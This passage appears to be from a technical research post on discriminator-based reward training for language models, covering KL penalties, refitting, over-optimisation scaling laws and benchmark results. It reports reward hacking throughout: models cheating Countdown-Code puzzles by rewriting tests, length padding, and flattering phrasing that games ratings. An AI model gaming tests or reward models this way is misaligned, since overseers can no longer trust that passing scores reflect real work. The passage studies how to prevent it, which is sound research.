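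The explanation is plausible, but matching the demonstrations can't fully account for the low cheating rate, because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. With an ideal refitted discriminator, a policy that cheated less than 10% of the time would earn extra reward for cheating, but VARL's policy ended up cheating only about 1% of the time. One reason may be that at this rate, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a cheating one, so training has few chances to reinforce cheating.

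### Where training settles with a refitted discriminator

Refitting also changes which β is right. With a frozen discriminator and the logit as the reward, β = 1 led exactly to the demonstration distribution μ, and anything smaller overshot. Now suppose that the developer refits an ideal discriminator on the current policy's outputs after every small update. The reward is then log(μ(y)/π(y)), which shrinks as the policy approaches the demonstrations. When π equals μ, the reward is zero for every response, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref. Training therefore settles before it reaches μ, where the two forces balance:

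log(μ(y)/π(y)) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c

The constant c is the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for π gives

π ∝ μ^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref^(β/(1+β))

This derivation is new here, as the papers on these methods don't seem to state the fixed point. It relies mainly on a result from Damani and colleagues, who show that the average logit reward under an ideal discriminator is −KL(π‖μ). The fixed point is the unique policy that minimises KL(π‖μ) + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

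In the running example, the demonstrators answer A 80% of the time and the reference policy 20%. The table compares the two cases.

| β | Chance of A, frozen | Chance of A, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.796 |

With refitting, β = 1 leaves the policy halfway between the reference policy and the demonstration distribution μ, measured in log-odds, and a smaller β brings it closer to μ. Even β = 0 is safe in this idealised setting, because the reward favours moving back towards μ if the policy overshoots. Developers use values of 0.01 and 0.001, which lead to absurd optima with a frozen discriminator but are about right with an ideal refitted one.

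The logit isn't the reward that PARED or VARL uses, but the result is similar for both. Near μ, where D is close to 0.5, a small rise in the logit raises log D by half as much and D by a quarter as much. The penalty therefore counts for twice as much with log D and four times as much with D. In the running example, log D with β = 0.01 settles at about 79% for A, and D with β = 0.001 at slightly under 80%. (This assumes that the verifier accepts both answers, that all the negatives come from the current policy, and that GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

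The shortfall at larger β comes from using a classifier's current output as the reward. Cai and colleagues instead derive RARO by seeking the reward whose optimal policy, under the KL penalty, gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Each update raises the reward on expert answers and lowers it on the policy's answers, and these changes accumulate. With an unrestricted reward function, the updates cancel only when the policy matches μ, whatever the value of β. At that point the reward equals β·log(μ/π_ref) plus a constant, which is just enough to keep the policy at μ despite the penalty. In practice, RARO's reward comes from the verdicts of a critic trained to be accurate, so this guarantee probably doesn't fully hold.

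### The moving target

All of this assumes tiny updates and an ideal discriminator after each one. At the opposite extreme, a developer would train the policy to its optimum before each refit. With β = 1 in the running example, the policy would match μ exactly after the first round, with an 80% chance of A. The new discriminator then couldn't distinguish the policy from the demonstrators, so its reward would be flat and the penalty would return the chance of A to 20%. The next round would raise it to 80% again, and the cycle would repeat forever. With β = 0.5 the swings would grow, with the chance of A going from 20% to 98.5%, then to 0.1%, then to almost 100%.

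The small β that brings the fixed point close to μ therefore also makes the process unstable unless the policy moves slowly between refits. PARED refits its discriminator once for each batch of responses. This takes little compute when the discriminator is a logistic regression, but GAD has to train a second language model as large as the student.

*DIAL* (2025), a method for training simulated users that talk to a chatbot, works in separate rounds instead of refitting continuously. The discriminator scores several alternative messages at each point in a conversation, and the highest-scoring one becomes the preferred message in a pair. The simulator then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred message relative to the rejected one without a reinforcement-learning loop. *DIAL* argues that this structure naturally prevents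 reward hacking. The structure should limit reward hacking, since each round uses only messages that the discriminator has scored and then stops, but any preference the discriminator has for a superficial feature would still affect every pair in that round.

Another difficulty with refitting is that the signal weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations, because the discriminator has less to detect. Cai and colleagues found training unstable with a critic that scored one answer at a time. They argue that such a critic ends up giving random rewards when the policy is as good as the expert. If eight equally good responses each have an even chance of a reward, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. In nearly every group, therefore, the update reinforces some responses over others even though they are equally good.

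GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because it magnifies small differences in score. RARO, like VARL, leaves it out.

PARED's runs from a fine-tuned model may show the effect of a weak signal. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrators' using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical and can reflect differences beyond their averages. In runs from the instruct model, the squared distance fell from 0.0650 to 0.0199. In runs from the fine-tuned model, it rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, despite refitting and although Gemini's verdicts improved. The AUC in those runs was close to chance at both the start (0.522) and the end (0.539), while the policy drifted away from the demonstrations in the features it was supposed to match.

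A discriminator that reads the full text provides a useful signal for longer. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, GAD's discriminator picked the teacher's response over the student's 89% of the time on average during adversarial training, so the student never came close to being indistinguishable for long. A fading signal is probably a more serious problem for discriminators that receive only a few features, while full-text discriminators are more likely to separate the two groups too easily.

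Ye and colleagues found in ablations that this balance matters. They normally fine-tune the student and train the discriminator together for one epoch before adversarial training. When they skipped the discriminator's training in that epoch, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. Skipping the student's fine-tuning instead gave 49.7, and they attribute the drop to a discriminator that could tell the two sources apart too easily. Using a 7-billion-parameter discriminator with a 3-billion-parameter student also lowered the score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

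### Keeping old responses

A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues describe a student that used to invent facts but starts refusing to answer after an update. The discriminator's new negative examples are all refusals, so it is no longer trained to penalise invented facts, and the student can drift back to inventing them.

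Their remedy, published in September 2026, is to keep earlier student responses as persistent negatives. A pool stores 4,096 comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier student response. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool. The pooled examples replace new ones, so the discriminator trains on no more data than under GAD. The student still learns only from its own new responses, which the updated discriminator scores.

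Ma and colleagues prove that the discriminator's loss on the mixed batch is at least half its loss on the old comparisons, so the discriminator can't reach a low total loss while getting the old comparisons badly wrong. They also prove that pooling reduces the error in the learned reward if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it introduces. The second result depends almost entirely on that condition, and whether it holds in practice has to be tested empirically.

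Ma and colleagues compared persistent negatives with GAD on two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four sets of test prompts and three language models as judges. Each judge rated the student's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10, and the student's score was its share of the two ratings combined. Averaged over the four test sets, persistent negatives scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GAD, depending on the student and the judge. All 24 comparisons favoured persistent negatives, but Ma and colleagues don't treat them as independent tests because they share prompts and reference answers.

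The discriminator's accuracy on the current student's responses also varied less with persistent negatives than with GAD. Over 748 updates, it fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with persistent negatives. The lowest accuracy was 41.4% with GAD and 46.1% with persistent negatives, and the standard deviations were 8.7 and 6.8 points. These figures come from a single run, and the two discriminators were judging different students, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the discriminator itself.

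At 256 comparisons per step, the pool covers only the latest 16 steps of training, a shorter span than the method's name suggests. This would help if the student returned to an old habit within those 16 steps, but not if it returned 100 steps later. RARO's buffer stores all past answers, and VARL's random sample covers the whole run. Damani and colleagues say they added the older samples to reduce forgetting and cycling between habits.

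A longer memory has a price, which follows from the density ratio. In PARED, the initial data, whose negatives all come from the starting policy, keep half the weight however long training lasts. The recent responses go back only 30 steps, with the weight falling by a tenth for each step of age. Suppose the starting policy answers A 70% of the time, the demonstrators answer A 80% of the time, and the KL penalty is negligible. When the current policy reaches 80%, the negatives contain A only 75% of the time, so the ideal discriminator still rewards A. The reward becomes flat only at 90%, when the average of the old and new policies is 80%. From a start of 20%, no policy could bring the average up to 80%, so even one that always answered A would still receive more reward for it. (This is another consequence of the formula that the papers don't discuss.)

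The bias is small for a 16-step pool, because the policy changes little in that time. Early responses make up a shrinking fraction of VARL's random sample as training continues, but they never disappear. In PARED, the fine-tuned policy's responses started out longer than the demonstrations, so the old negatives should have pushed them to become shorter than the demonstrations. Something else must have raised their mean length to 648 tokens.

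### Keeping the two models in balance

VARL's rule of skipping the discriminator's update when its accuracy is 80% or higher also offers some protection against exploits. If the policy finds a trick that earns high scores, the discriminator misclassifies more of the policy's outputs as demonstrations, and updates resume once its accuracy falls below 80%.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a similar rule for a model that plays chords along with a person. The discriminator learns only when the policy's adversarial reward, −log(1−D), has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. For a single output, a reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stays frozen until it scores the policy's outputs as more likely to be real music than not. Neither rule depends much on the quality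 of the demonstrations, and a developer has to find both thresholds by trial.

Fanconi and colleagues worry about the opposite imbalance. If the discriminator takes only one training step per policy step, it may lag behind, and the policy can exploit its errors. They give the discriminator several steps per policy update and a buffer of old examples. They also clip each token's reward to a fixed range so that a single token with an extreme logit can't dominate the update.

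RARO instead changes the critic's task by letting it call a tie. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, a fixed amount τ for a tie, and nothing for choosing the policy's answer. If τ is 0.6, the critic does best by naming an answer when it's more than 60% sure and calling a tie otherwise. When the two answers are equally good, the policy receives the same tie reward for every response in a group, so the random updates disappear. Cai and colleagues report that allowing ties was crucial for performance.

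Sharing one language model between RARO's policy and critic saves memory and lets one batch train both roles. Cai and colleagues also expect it to help generalisation. It might make the critic miss the same errors as the policy, though they report no evidence of this.

These devices reduce instability but do not remove it. Damani and colleagues list the instability of adversarial training as a main limitation, which they minimised through engineering effort. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in PARED, perhaps because its discriminator has only 45 numbers to fit for each audience.

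### Restricting what the discriminator receives

A developer can also prevent an exploit by hiding the property that makes it possible from the discriminator. Damani and colleagues tested this on stories people wrote in reply to Reddit prompts. One version of VARL's discriminator received the full stories, and the other received Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's short descriptions of their plot, style and tone.

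The full-text discriminator relied heavily on length. The policy's responses swung between long and short during training. Its reward from the verifier, another language model that compared each story with a human one, was lower than with the descriptions. The discriminator kept learning throughout, so refitting alone didn't solve the problem. The swings resemble the overshooting in the two-response example, where the policy moves too far one way before the discriminator corrects it, then too far the other way.

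Training was more stable with the descriptions. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator could then rely on higher-level properties of the stories, but they compared only these two inputs. The descriptions hid word choice, spelling and formatting as well as length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding length.

If a property is hidden from the discriminator, the score can't help the policy match it. Two stories with the same description get the same D, even if one repeats a paragraph three times. In the bug-fixing task, VARL's discriminator never receives the model's reasoning, so the reasoning could become unreadable without lowering the discriminator's reward. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for PARED, which can't recover any demonstrated behaviour that its features don't show.

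Refitting the discriminator doesn't help it detect a property its features don't capture, because the new negatives pass through the same feature map. Suppose PARED's policy learns a flattering phrase that raises Gemma's helpfulness rating without making the answer more helpful. If the ratings rise above the demonstrators', a refitted discriminator can lower the reward for high ratings. But if the phrase gives poor answers the same ratings as the demonstrations, the discriminator can't tell them apart. Its AUC would be 0.5, the same as if the policy had learned to write like the demonstrators.

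## How far does the KL penalty limit over-optimisation?

Refitting only counters exploits that the discriminator can detect, and hiding a feature only helps if the developer knows which feature will cause trouble. The KL penalty has neither limitation, because it lowers the objective for any departure from the reference policy, whether the change is an exploit or an improvement. How well it protects against over-optimisation depends on how large a departure it still allows.

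### A ceiling on drift

The reference policy pays no penalty, so its objective is just its average reward. The optimal policy π* must do at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

No policy's average reward can exceed the highest possible reward, so rearranging gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (max r − E_ref[r]) / β

With a frozen discriminator, the same ceiling applies to any policy whose objective is no lower than it was at the start of training.

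When the reward is log D, its maximum is 0, so if it averages −1 under the reference policy, the ceiling on the KL divergence is 1/β nats. The table shows what this means for a habit that is rare in the reference policy's responses. If the habit appears in a fraction q of those responses, a policy that always has it diverges from the reference policy by at least log(1/q) nats.

| β | Ceiling (nats) | Rarest habit that could spread to every response |
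|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | one response in 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | one in 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | one in 10⁴³ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | one in 10⁴³⁴ |

At PARED's β of 0.01, the ceiling rules out almost nothing. PARED's frozen discriminator rewarded extra length, which could raise D from 0.5 to about 0.95 for adults. That would add 0.64 to log D, enough to offset the penalty for 64 nats of drift.

If the reward is D and it averages 0.5, the ceiling on the KL divergence is 0.5/β, or 500 nats at VARL's β of 0.001. The logit of D and −log(1−D) have no maximum, so the formula gives no ceiling for these rewards unless the developer clips them.

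### What drift can do to quality

A second bound connects drift to quality. Let V be a response's true quality, and suppose that V has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ among the reference policy's responses. By a standard inequality for KL divergence, every positive number t satisfies

E_π[V] − E_ref[V] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

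E_π[V] − E_ref[V] ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this bound for normally distributed rewards. The same argument works for any sub-Gaussian quantity, which roughly means one whose extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution. In the first example of a KL penalty, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, σ was 0.5. Raising A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 produced a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and raised the average reward by 0.40. The bound allows an increase of at most 0.43, so it can be quite tight.

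Replacing V with −V shows that quality can't fall by more than the same amount. This is the strongest guarantee about quality that the penalty provides, and it's weak at the drifts in the table. At 10 nats, average quality could fall by 4.5 standard deviations, to a level below which only about four in a million of the reference policy's responses lie. At 100 nats, the limit is 14 standard deviations. To keep the possible loss within one standard deviation, the policy must stay within 0.5 nats. In the log D example, the ceiling is 0.5 nats or lower only when β is at least 2.

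These are worst cases, and most drift does far less harm. How much it does in practice is a question for experiments.

### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

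The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and between proxies. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Since KL is d squared, best-of-n loses its whole gain when KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats.

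One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so the steady decline only appears in averages over many questions.

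Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted from its starting point. A larger coefficient made the policy settle closer to that point, as stopping the run earlier would have done. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes at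 each update, which slows drift even without an explicit penalty.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. Training can change a policy in ways that affect neither score, and all of those changes add to the KL. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting a ceiling of 100 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁴ samples to reach that KL, but a trained policy could reach it partly through harmless changes in wording. For the same reason, a developer can't use the KL at which best-of-n peaks as the limit for training.

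Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the gold score rises by b·d·log k if a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and uses a new reward model in each. They derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they didn't test it. If the prediction holds, new reward models raise the gold score at a given total distance, while the penalty only sets the distance. PARED's results are consistent with this, since refitting the reward model stopped the growth in length at the same β.

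These results all came from GPT-3 models and preference reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the objective for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Small models and runs with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests that a strict penalty may not prevent padding, because long responses are usually not very rare under the reference policy and a model can write more of them with little increase in KL.

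### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They consider M comparisons between pairs of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. The best possible gain is then at most

σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Let p be the chance that a response in the data is a possible answer to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of them are possible answers to the prompt. Even a policy that always gave the best of these could expect to gain only about as much as the best of 2pM random draws. Any drift beyond about log(pM) nats uses information that the data don't contain.

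To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%, so the experiment hardly separates √(log M) from log M. The pattern also held when they reweighted the samples by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty. They didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning.

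The gain grows slowly with more data. If it is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by about 40%.

PARED used 4,000 demonstrations. If each counts as one comparison with a policy output, the rule suggests a KL budget of about 8 nats, or less if p is well below 1. In the log D example, β would have to be at least 0.12, or 12 times PARED's value, to guarantee that the KL stays within this budget. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because the theory ignores constant factors and concerns judgments of quality, which demonstrations don't directly provide.

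The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the theory, the proxy is the average true reward given the data, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that is systematically wrong.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The bound on quality assumes that extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they aren't. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

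Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy could raise the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000. This would increase its average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.013 nats. Raising the share with errors above a million to one in a million would also add about 1, with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. The divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, so a policy can achieve an arbitrarily large average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. No value of β prevents this. The policy's responses would be almost unchanged apart from a few absurd ones, so their average quality needn't improve.

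This doesn't work when the error has a light tail. If errors above x have probability e⁻ˣ, the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large x is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error X and quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

They tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest reward they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the sequence was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

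Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen so far. The more likely cause is a failure of the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Padding, for example, can raise a reward model's error and lower quality at the same time.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A discriminator's score D is bounded because it lies between 0 and 1. Log D has no lower bound, but it also avoids this case because it never exceeds 0 and only large positive rewards are worth exploiting. The bound has to apply to each response's reward. If a developer applied a sigmoid only to the average reward, near-optimal policies would again be no better than the reference policy.

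The logit has no upper limit, but an ideal one still has a light upper tail. Its exponential is the density ratio μ/π_ref, and the average of this ratio over the reference policy's responses can't exceed 1:

E_ref[μ(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ μ(y) ≤ 1

A ratio above eˣ can therefore occur in at most a fraction e⁻ˣ of the responses. In the running example, the ratios are 4 and 1/4, and their average is 0.2·4 + 0.8·0.25 = 1. Doubling every logit, as the overconfident discriminator did, still leaves a light tail. Of the four rewards that Damani and colleagues analysed, only the square root of D/(1−D) can be heavy-tailed when the discriminator is ideal. (Kwa and colleagues don't discuss discriminators. This follows from the density ratio.)

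A developer can check whether a trained discriminator is far from ideal by averaging D/(1−D) over fresh responses from the reference policy. A result well above 1 means the discriminator scores some responses far too high. A result near 1 is less informative, because a sample of a few thousand responses can easily miss such responses if they are rare.

### A penalty that grows faster

The weakness in the heavy-tailed example is that KL grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The χ² divergence uses the square of that ratio:

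χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²]

Making the one-in-a-billion errors a million times as common raises the KL divergence by 0.013 nats, but the χ² divergence by about 1,000. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the average error changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. This holds whenever the error has finite variance, even if its tail is heavy.

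The optimal policy under a χ² penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/(2β))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, and it never exceeds 1 + (max r − E_ref[r])/(2β). With log D averaging −1 and β = 0.01, no response can become more than 51 times as likely as under the reference policy, which limits the drift to 3.9 nats. With a KL penalty and the same β, the limit on the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰. The two coefficients aren't on the same scale, but the difference in how fast the limits grow is real.

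This protection also blocks some improvements. The policy could produce the rare response from earlier, with its density ratio of 100, only about half as often as the demonstrators do. The limit is a bigger problem for long texts. If a policy makes every token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 145 times as likely, which exceeds the limit. A χ² penalty on whole responses could therefore prevent small, harmless changes in style.

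The main proposals for χ² penalties come from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). Aouad and colleagues list the second among the pessimistic methods that can reduce over-optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* also argues for penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches rather than in its individual actions. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on situations has the same weakness as one on actions, so the choice of divergence is what matters.

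### The penalty compared with a discriminator

Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty can prevent cheating without a discriminator. They used the Countdown-Code puzzles, which a model can pass by rewriting the test. They fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations and then trained it on the verifier's reward alone, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In all three runs, the final policy cheated more than 96% of the time. VARL, which uses the discriminator, cheated 1% of the time with β = 0.001. It also cheated very little in their main experiment, which had no KL penalty, so the low rate is due to the discriminator.

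One proposed explanation for the KL penalty's failure to prevent cheating is that it constrains the model token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A cheating response can reuse many tokens and local patterns from the fine-tuned model and so have a low KL.

The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences, so adding up tokens loses nothing. However, KL measures how improbable a response was under the reference policy, and cheating probably wasn't improbable. If the fine-tuned model copied the demonstrators' cheating rate of 10%, raising it to 96% adds as little as 2.05 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.01, that lowers the objective by 0.02, while passing the test instead of failing it raises the reward by 1.

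A larger β wouldn't solve this either. Suppose the reference policy solves a puzzle 20% of the time, cheats 10% of the time and fails otherwise. The verifier gives solving and cheating the same reward, so the optimal policy solves the puzzle twice as often as it cheats whatever β is, and a larger β reduces both in the same proportion. With β close to zero, the policy solves the puzzle 67% of the time and cheats 33% of the time. With β = 1, it solves 36%, cheats 18% and fails 46%.

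The trained policies cheated even more than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that cheating is almost the only way to pass puzzles the model can rarely solve. Another is that the same trick works on every puzzle, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on the others.

A discriminator's score, D, separates honest solutions from cheating ones that would otherwise earn the same reward. If D is 0.1 higher for an honest solution than for a cheating one, the optimal policy at a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the honest one over the cheating one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

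The penalty did somewhat better on stories. Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model for 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared them with human stories. A larger β kept the stories more human-like but reduced the gain in how often a judge preferred them to human ones. Even at β = 0.01, the penalised model's stories were less human-like than VARL's. VARL's stories were also more varied, and the judge preferred them to human stories about as often as it did those from the penalised runs. In the main story experiment, with β = 0.001, more than half of the stories from the model trained on the verifier alone had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. If the reference policy matched the human rate, that shift would require only about 0.5 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty would lower the objective by only about 0.0005.

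These experiments cover only small coefficients. On stories, β = 0.01 already reduced the gain, so larger values would probably reduce it further, but these runs don't show what β = 0.1 would do. The exploited reward also came from a verifier, not a discriminator. A verifier that accepts both honest and cheating answers gives them the same score, whereas a discriminator's errors are often small differences in score that a larger β could outweigh.

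Testing that would require comparing a range of β values with a discriminator as the reward, which neither PARED nor VARL does. Wiliński's group report only β = 0.01, and Damani's group varied β only in the runs without a discriminator. PARED's frozen run would be a good place to start. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the fine-tuned model's responses was as long as those at the end of that run. Making every response that long would then mean a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty would be 0.07, far less than the 0.64 that the extra length could add to log D. At β = 0.1 it would be 0.69, slightly more than the gain from padding every response.

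## Does training on a discriminator score improve language models?

Training on a discriminator's score is slower and more complicated than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it is only worth using if it produces a better model from the same demonstrations. In chat, it usually does produce a modestly better model, most reliably when the model has already been through SFT. On tasks with right and wrong answers, training with a discriminator that scores only the finished answer has improved accuracy only slightly.

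### Gains after fine-tuning

The PARED experiments include the most baselines. Wiliński and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-5.1 answer each twice, once for adults and once for children. For children, they instructed GPT-5.1 in the system prompt to refuse anything even slightly controversial and suggest talking to a trusted adult. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received only a label for the audience, "Population: A" or "Population: B".

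Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the intended audience, compared each trained model with the original instruct model on 400 new prompts per audience. The win rates exclude ties.

| Method | Starting point | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Instruct model | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| DPO | Instruct model | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Direct ratings | Instruct model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
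| PARED | Instruct model | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| DPO | SFT model | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct ratings | SFT model | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| PARED | SFT model | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The DPO runs used GPT-5.1's responses as preferred and the policy's own as rejected. The runs with direct ratings used the average of Gemma 3 27B's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward, instead of a discriminator's score. These ratings are two of the eight numbers that PARED's discriminator receives.

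After SFT, PARED raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Its lead over DPO is less certain because their intervals overlap and DPO had much less training. DPO went through 4,000 pairs once, while PARED sampled and scored about 80,000 responses. When DPO started from the instruct model, 344 of the 800 comparisons were ties, which suggests that the short run barely changed the model. DPO might have done better with a longer run.

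Extra training alone doesn't explain PARED's gain, because the runs with direct ratings used the same number of training steps and made the SFT model worse. Wiliński and colleagues conclude that it helps to learn how the ratings characterise the demonstrations instead of simply maximising them.

The rating instructions may explain why maximising the ratings did harm. Any refusal, however sensible, scores only 1 or 2 for helpfulness, and refusing a harmful request scores 9 or 10 for harmlessness. Answering the harmful request in full scores roughly the reverse. Both responses average about 5.5, so the direct reward does not favour refusing over answering, even when the user is a child. PARED's discriminator for children can learn that the demonstrations typically combine low helpfulness with high harmlessness. This fits the results, since using the ratings directly as the reward lowered the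 SFT model's win rate by 6.8 points for children and 3.3 for adults.

### What SFT supplies

When training started from the instruct model, PARED reached only 72.1%, well below SFT. It did slightly better than SFT on adults' responses (75.3% against 71.9%) but much worse on children's (68.7% against 85.8%).

A likely reason is that the policy has to sample a response before the score can reinforce it, and an instruct model given the label "Population: B" is unlikely to write a gentle refusal that mentions a parent or teacher. SFT trains the model on such responses directly, and the discriminator's score can then refine them. The adult style is already closer to what the instruct model writes.

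The same split appeared with only 500 demonstrations. PARED trained from the instruct model beat SFT for adults (68.2% to 46.9%) but lost to it for children (60.8% to 68.6%). Across both audiences, SFT reached 57.9%, PARED from the instruct model 64.6%, and PARED after SFT 65.5%.

These results suggest that the score is most useful when demonstrations are scarce, but two other findings weaken the case. The same instruct model reached 72.4% when trained with direct ratings as the reward, which requires no demonstrations, although that run had 4,000 training prompts instead of 500. And when the discriminator didn't receive length as an input, PARED after SFT on 500 demonstrations reached 58.0%, the same as SFT alone in that round of judging. PARED didn't do better even though Wiliński and colleagues had picked its checkpoint using the same test judgments, which gave it an advantage.

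A test on another dataset supports the explanation about unfamiliar styles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, all for ordinary adults, for prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The Qwen model reached 56.1% with SFT, 66.6% with SFT followed by PARED, and 71.7% with PARED alone. Because the demonstrations had no special audience, the policy didn't need SFT first. SFT may even have lowered its score, though the intervals for the two PARED runs overlap.

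### A contrary result with Gemma

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment for adults and children with a different policy, Gemma 3 4B. SFT on GPT-5.1's demonstrations brought no measurable benefit (a 50.1% win rate). Adding PARED raised the win rate to 61.8%, with most of the gain in responses for children. In a direct comparison, the PARED model beat the SFT model 65.9% of the time. But direct ratings after SFT reached 75.9%, far more than PARED. DPO reached 54.2%, but the comparison was hardly fair to it because the rejected responses came from Qwen rather than Gemma.

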